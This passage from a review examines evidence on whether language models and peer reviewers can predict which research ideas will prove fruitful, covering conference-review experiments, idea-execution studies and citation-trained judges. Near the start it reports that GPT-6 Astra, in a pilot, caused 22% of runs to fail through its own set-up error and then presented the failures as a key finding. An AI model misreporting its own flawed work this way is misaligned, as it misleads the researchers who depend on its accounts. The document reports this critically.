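*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standard on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments, which fits what Zhong and colleagues concluded from weaker models. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about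 the models. A person with good research taste would probably also have found the result interesting, but would have checked the set-up first.

The November round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to tell which findings mattered most. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

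That preference matters for any system, such as OMNI-EPIC, in which a model both invents tasks and judges whether they are interesting. However, Epoch's tests cover only a few tasks from a single organisation, and a low grade can result from poor execution as easily as poor choices.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had recent frontier models try to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models may have chosen unpromising ideas or carried out good ones badly.

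In political science, the strongest models have nearly the opposite weakness. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics, 15 times each. Doctoral students and language models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political scientist James Snyder, without knowing which were which. For almost all frontier models released since January 2026, the graders more often preferred the model's research design. But they usually thought Snyder's questions would teach them more.

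This seems to contradict IdeaTaste, where models came closer to researchers on problems than on approaches, but the two studies measured different things. A model can choose a problem that many researchers work on but that isn't important. Political scientists also have well-known research designs that work well, such as studying a change in the law that affected only some places. A model can learn these designs from text, whereas approaches in machine learning more often have to be new.

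Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, which probably makes their designs easier to beat. The models had also read summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste, so they had some information about the competing work. On the other hand, Hall and Myers chose papers that other researchers often cite, so the questions in them had already attracted the field's attention.

The doctoral students did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They could still prefer Snyder's questions on average, but the noise ceiling for judging any particular question would be very low. A model with excellent taste in questions could then still fail to match the graders, because they would have no shared judgment to match.

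## Whether judged interest predicts later success

A model that perfectly shared researchers' taste would also share their mistakes, so the value of copying that taste depends on how well researchers can predict what will succeed. Peer review offers a way to check this, because experts score each paper before anyone knows how influential it will be, and those scores can be compared with the paper's influence years later.

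### How well reviewers predict influence

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited an experiment they had run as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, a leading machine-learning conference. They had sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees that decided separately. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have disagreed on 36%.

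Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other one accepted. That figure is based on about 40 papers, so the true overlap could be roughly 38% to 64%, but repeating the experiment in 2021 gave much the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a second round of reviewing would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers, and *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of the papers they both reviewed.

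When two committees disagree, one may still be right. To find out whether reviewers had any foresight, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. They took the logarithm of each count so that a few famous papers would not dominate. The table shows three of the scores reviewers gave.

| Reviewers' score | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with later citations, accepted papers |
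|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential for a major impact, yes or no | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The quality score, which mostly decided what the conference accepted, had no detectable relation to later citations. Reviewers also judged whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact on some of the community. This was the closest they came to judging whether a paper was interesting, and their answers weakly predicted citations. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also makes a paper easier to cite.

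Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere. The quality scores of these papers correlated with their citations at 0.22. One was cited more than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not strong ones.

The figure of 0.05 probably understates how well reviewers' scores predict citations. A conference accepts mostly high-scoring papers, and a correlation shrinks when everything in the sample has a similar score. Suppose that scores and citations correlate at 0.3 across all submissions, that both follow bell curves, and that the conference accepts the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among the rest. The observed correlation matches this exactly for rejected papers but is about two standard errors lower for accepted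 ones. An overall correlation of 0.3 or slightly less therefore seems a reasonable guess, close to the value the earlier calculation assumed for human interest and fruitfulness.

Even this weak foresight could be useful in a filter like OMNI's, because the reviewers were best at ruling out poor work. They were mostly unable to identify the most promising work, which a system designed to pick the single best idea would need to do.

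A model might also predict better than the people it learned from, because it can average over far more of them. The two committees' answers about impact correlated at only 0.27, so much of each answer was chance or personal opinion. A standard correction estimates how well the answers would predict citations if a very large number of reviewers had given them:

$$\frac{0.16}{\sqrt{0.27}} \approx 0.31$$

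This estimate is rough, because the 0.27 comes from all the papers that two committees reviewed, while the 0.16 comes only from accepted ones. But it suggests that reviewers as a group knew roughly twice as much about future impact as a single committee's answers showed.

### Attention and worth

Citations are the most common measure of later success because they are easy to count without anyone's judgment. They are also somewhat related to fruitfulness, since a citation often means that later work used an earlier result.

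But researchers can cite only what they have noticed. Trehan and Chopra avoided citations in their test because earlier research had found that citation counts reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of the venue and network effects more than the quality of the work. Researchers also sometimes cite a paper to refute it, and companies that use a method in a product usually don't cite anything.

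Acceptance at a leading conference itself affects how often a paper is cited, because it gives the paper a larger audience. A model that learns to predict citations may therefore be partly learning which papers reviewers accept. Citations also take time to accumulate, so first-year counts favour topics that many people are already working on, and work that few people understand at first may look like a failure.

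For these reasons, *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that score research ideas, treats reviews of a submitted paper, later citations, and experts' judgments of the idea itself as separate measures. A model could do well on one and badly on the others.

### Ideas before and after someone tried them

Conference reviewers see finished papers, which include results showing whether the idea worked. A model of interestingness has to judge ideas before anyone has tried them. For example, IdeaTaste's scores for expected success were guesses, and Zhong and colleagues had no results to check them against.

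In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out research ideas about language models from an earlier study. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. Experts had already scored all of them. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or a model had supplied the idea.

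All scores in the table run from 1 to 10. The last two columns show how well an idea's score before the work predicted its score afterwards.

| Score | Human ideas, before and after | Model ideas, before and after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
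| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Before anyone had run the experiments, experts found the model's ideas clearly more exciting than the human ones. Knowledge of the outcome couldn't have influenced these first scores. Afterwards, the human ideas were slightly ahead on every score, though none of these differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

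The correlations are more directly relevant to whether interest predicts success, but they are close to useless for prediction. They are also very imprecise, because they come from only 19 human ideas and 24 from the model. The correlation for excitement about the model's ideas is −0.32, but the true value could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.10. The correlation for human ideas is 0.21, with a range of about −0.28 to 0.60, so the true value could be near 0.3, as for the conference reviewers, or it could be zero.

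Part of the reason for the fall is that experts reading a proposal tended to assume the method would work and seldom looked closely at the experiment plan. One of the model's ideas relied on a dataset that did not exist. Another had impressed the experts because it included a study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out had a language model do the rating instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human judges. Six of the model's ideas lost a planned human study in this way, but excluding them from the analysis didn't change the overall result.

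People made all of these judgments, so the study doesn't test whether a model can rate ideas. It does show that a model can write proposals that excite people on first reading but aren't any good. If a model of interestingness has the same weakness as the experts, an open-ended system would keep selecting such proposals.

The scores also measure only short-term success. Reviewers scored four-page papers that each reported a few months' work, and all the ideas were about prompting, meaning new ways to word or arrange a model's instructions. The effectiveness score comes closest to measuring whether an idea worked, since it is based on a comparison with established methods. None of the scores shows whether an idea led to anything further, although several of the researchers did develop their projects into papers.

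### A model's ratings and later papers

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) examined ratings made by a model. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 200 ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them, it started from an existing paper and could search the literature up to June 2023, while for the rest it was given only the name of a topic. A different model, Qwen3-32B, then rated every idea.

Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. Each paper *p* has an impact score

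$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat c(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where *ĉ(p)* is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *v(p)* is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of the highest-scoring paper that closely resembles it, or zero if there is no such paper. The table shows the rank correlation between these scores and Qwen3-32B's ratings.

| Qwen3-32B's rating | Ideas written with access to the literature | Ideas written from a topic name |
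|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Expected impact | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Feasibility | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Overall | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel. The higher Qwen3-32B rated an idea's novelty or importance, the lower the idea tended to score, though only the first three correlations in the first column were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence of poor foresight, because the score mostly measures resemblance to published work. Citations add little to it, since dividing by the range of citation counts leaves ordinary papers close to zero. The median score for ideas written with access to the literature was 0.403, barely more than the 0.4 that an idea gets for resembling any paper at a leading conference. An original idea that nobody pursued scores zero, however good it is.

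Another problem is that the judge, Qwen3-32B, is a 2025 model and had probably been trained on many of the papers that were supposed to represent the future. It would reasonably rate a 2023 idea as unoriginal if the idea resembled a well-known 2024 paper. That alone could produce a negative correlation between judged novelty and later success.

Leakage could also have affected the ideas. Llama-3.3-70B's training data run to December 2023, six months after the date when Jiang starts counting papers as future ones, so the model could have read some of the papers it was meant to anticipate. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the training data to end before that date.

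The individual cases are more persuasive than the correlations, which may prove little. Qwen3-32B gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of many agents, which was too broad to match any paper. It gave 7.33 to a specific plan for making image generators more efficient, which closely matched a paper with 53 citations. Its overall ratings for the two sets of ideas were also almost the same, at 7.44 and 7.40, although 81% of the ideas written with access to the literature resembled a later paper, compared with 42% of the others. A judge that doesn't distinguish a broad theme from a workable plan would be a poor guide for research.

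*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates the impact of AI-generated ideas from the citations of similar papers. The ideas scored 0.387 on average, compared with 0.492 for human papers that followed up the same earlier work. But for human papers, this estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with their actual citations. The lower average for AI-generated ideas is therefore better evidence that they lie in less-cited areas than that they would have had less influence.

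### Training a judge on citations

If ordinary training leaves a model with little foresight, a developer can try to add it by training on outcomes. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had clearly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct prediction.

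Such models may have learned in training which old papers became famous, so Tong and colleagues also tested each model on papers that came out after its release. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models got right in both orders. Random guessing would again score 25%, or 50% if the model picked the same paper in both orders.

| Model | Before citation training | After citation training |
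|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5% | 58.7% |

The rows for Qwen3 use 194 pairs from September to December 2025, and the other rows use 904 pairs from throughout 2025.

This is the best evidence so far that language models can predict something about the later success of research. The Qwen3 models scored well above chance before they saw the citation pairs, and training on the pairs added about 12 percentage points. The models had already been post-trained, so the test doesn't show how much of their ability came from pretraining. For the weaker models, some of the gain must come from learning to give the same answer in both orders of a pair. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started at 23%, slightly worse than random guessing.

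The model's task was also easier because the two papers in each pair had to differ by at least half of the larger citation count, and by at least 32 citations in computer science and physics. Gaps this large raise any judge's accuracy. A judge whose scores correlate with citations at 0.3 would rank about 60% of random pairs correctly, but about 67% of pairs whose citations lie two standard deviations apart. To rank 80% correctly, a judge would need a correlation of about 0.8 if the pairs were random, but only about 0.5 if they were that far apart. This may partly explain why Gangloff's judge, which compared results within papers, reached only 59%.

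The models also had to predict success over only a short period. Tong and colleagues counted the citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when papers from the last four months of 2025 had been out for about 7 to 11 months. A paper that gathers dozens of citations that quickly is usually on a topic that was already popular. The models could therefore do well by knowing which topics were popular, which is useful but has little to do with recognising an unlikely stepping stone to later discoveries.

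Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest shortcuts. The gains remained at 8 to 12 points when both papers involved the same professor or were on closely related topics. A model trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, so it had learned something more general than which subfields are popular. The gains were smaller on biology preprints, where Qwen3-30B rose from 65% to 71%.

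Another test by Tong and colleagues suggests that the models learned partly to predict how much attention a paper gets. The test used pairs of papers that had received very different amounts of notice on social media, in the news and elsewhere online. Training on citations raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy at choosing the more noticed paper from 78% to 86%. They present this as a sign that the judgment carries over to other measures of community response. But the test can't distinguish a sense of what is worthwhile from a sense of what gets noticed.

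The models also read abstracts of finished work, which usually report whether the method succeeded. They were asked which paper had more citations, with no mention of interest. A model might predict citations well and still be poor at judging which ideas are interesting, because the two tasks use different parts of what it has learned.

Some models do well without special training. GPT-5.4 was right on 81.6% of mostly older pairs of papers, close to the 82.7% scored by the best model that Tong and colleagues trained. GPT-5.4 may have been relying on memory, since it could have read about many of those papers during training. *TastyBench*, an early forum post about a similar test, reported that models near the frontier were quite bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations. The post suggested that citations might be a flawed measure.

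Developers can also train models on publication decisions instead of citations. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes models trained on publication records in eight disciplines. The trained models did better than their original versions in all 24 combinations of model and field, and they distinguished between research ideas better than experienced human gatekeepers did. This fits the idea that a model can learn the average judgment of many committees and drop the personal part of each opinion. But these models learned what journals publish, so they would share any mistake that reviewers have in common.

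### Ideas written to please the judge

Tong and colleagues then used their trained judge to train another model to propose ideas. For each of 4,000 papers, this model wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared them in pairs, and the model was rewarded for each idea according to how many of the others it beat. Three other language models compared the 30-billion-parameter version's ideas from before and after this training, and preferred the later ones 81.5% of the time.

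Most of this improvement didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that hadn't been trained on the citation pairs, the win rate was still 73%. The remaining difference may reflect some knowledge of what researchers cite. However, no one carried out any of the ideas, and the only evidence that they improved is the judgments of other language models.

Together, the three models that compared the ideas had picked the more cited of two real papers 84% of the time. That accuracy may not hold for text that another model has learned to write to win such comparisons, because of Goodhart's law. Si and colleagues' experiment shows that an idea's appeal can be a poor guide to its results, since ideas that experts found more exciting lost their lead once someone had tried them.

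*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trains a model to write proposals that resemble later papers. Graduate students compared the trained model's proposals with proposals based on published papers, and each side won 25 comparisons, with 10 ties. That is a good result for the model, but it may partly reflect how little the students agreed. All three judges of a pair gave the same answer in only 5 to 12% of cases. If they had chosen at random among the two proposals and a tie, all three would have agreed about 11% of the time.

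### Whether experts agree before the outcome

AI safety has few countable outcomes, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used researchers' preferences as the standard in *TASTE*. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other on which of two proposals they preferred 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

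The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a proposal. No other model did clearly better than chance. Leakage into the models' training data is unlikely, since Baig and colleagues collected the judgments themselves and share them only on request. Newer models have since come out, but they would have to do much better to match the researchers.

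Each proposal answered a question, and both the researchers and the models were instructed not to worry about how well it did so. The models still favoured the proposal that answered the question better, a habit that post-training might encourage and that explained part of their difficulty. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, although there were only 18 such pairs.

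A model that reached 77% would be a good substitute for these researchers' opinions. Nobody has checked whether the proposals they preferred lead to better research, and Si and colleagues' results give little reason to assume they do. The low agreement before discussion also casts doubt on the idea that text contains a single expert view of which safety research is promising. If experienced people reading the same proposals initially agree no more often than chance, their writing may not agree much either.

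Models can be poor at recognising even proposals that have little chance of working. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts with those of experts who had read only the proposal. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B called almost everything sound and caught only 5.4% of the unsound proposals. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. It could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but its answers to the ordinary prompt didn't show this. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a stronger one may do better, but the effect of the prompt's wording is a reason to check any judge on proposals known to be bad.

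### Predicting a result and wanting to know it

A good forecast of whether an experiment will work is different from a good judgment of whether to run it. Suppose one idea has a 90% chance of a small improvement worth 1 unit, and another has a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth 20. The first will probably work and the second will probably fail, but their expected values are

$$0.9 \times 1 = 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 20 = 2$$

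A judge that always picked the idea most likely to succeed could pass over more informative experiments. Even a failure can be worth something if it surprises people. An experiment with two possible results yields the most information on average when they are equally likely. It then yields 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits when one result has a 90% chance.

The experts in Si and colleagues' study rated proposals for both expected effectiveness and excitement. Their effectiveness scores were forecasts, and they hardly predicted how well the methods worked. Their excitement was often conditional on success. One wrote of a proposal, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that it was hard to predict whether they would be. That opinion could be sound even if the method then failed. A low correlation between excitement and outcome may therefore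 show that experts can't forecast results, but not that they misjudge which results would matter.

The researchers Baig and colleagues studied also disagreed for both reasons. In recordings of their discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Better forecasts could settle these, but not the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of making progress. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a careful model should at least be able to avoid.

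Si and colleagues suggest training models to forecast whether an idea will work, and cite work by Wen and others that uses papers with known results. Such a model would save a laboratory much wasted effort. But someone would still have to decide which successes are worth having, and papers with known results mostly cover questions that a researcher already thought worth asking.

The same limit applies to the famous mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026. Mathematicians had singled out those problems long before, so the proofs show great skill at solving problems rather than at choosing them.

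When experiments are quick, a system can test ideas instead of predicting which will work. Trehan and Chopra describe a 2026 project in which Si and others ran models' research ideas on graphics processors and used the results to improve the ideas. CODE-SHARP similarly keeps a new skill only after an agent has made progress on it. Both methods need a measure of success that someone has chosen beforehand, and both get a result within one experiment or training run. If an idea failed this test but made a later discovery possible, both methods would treat it like any other failure.
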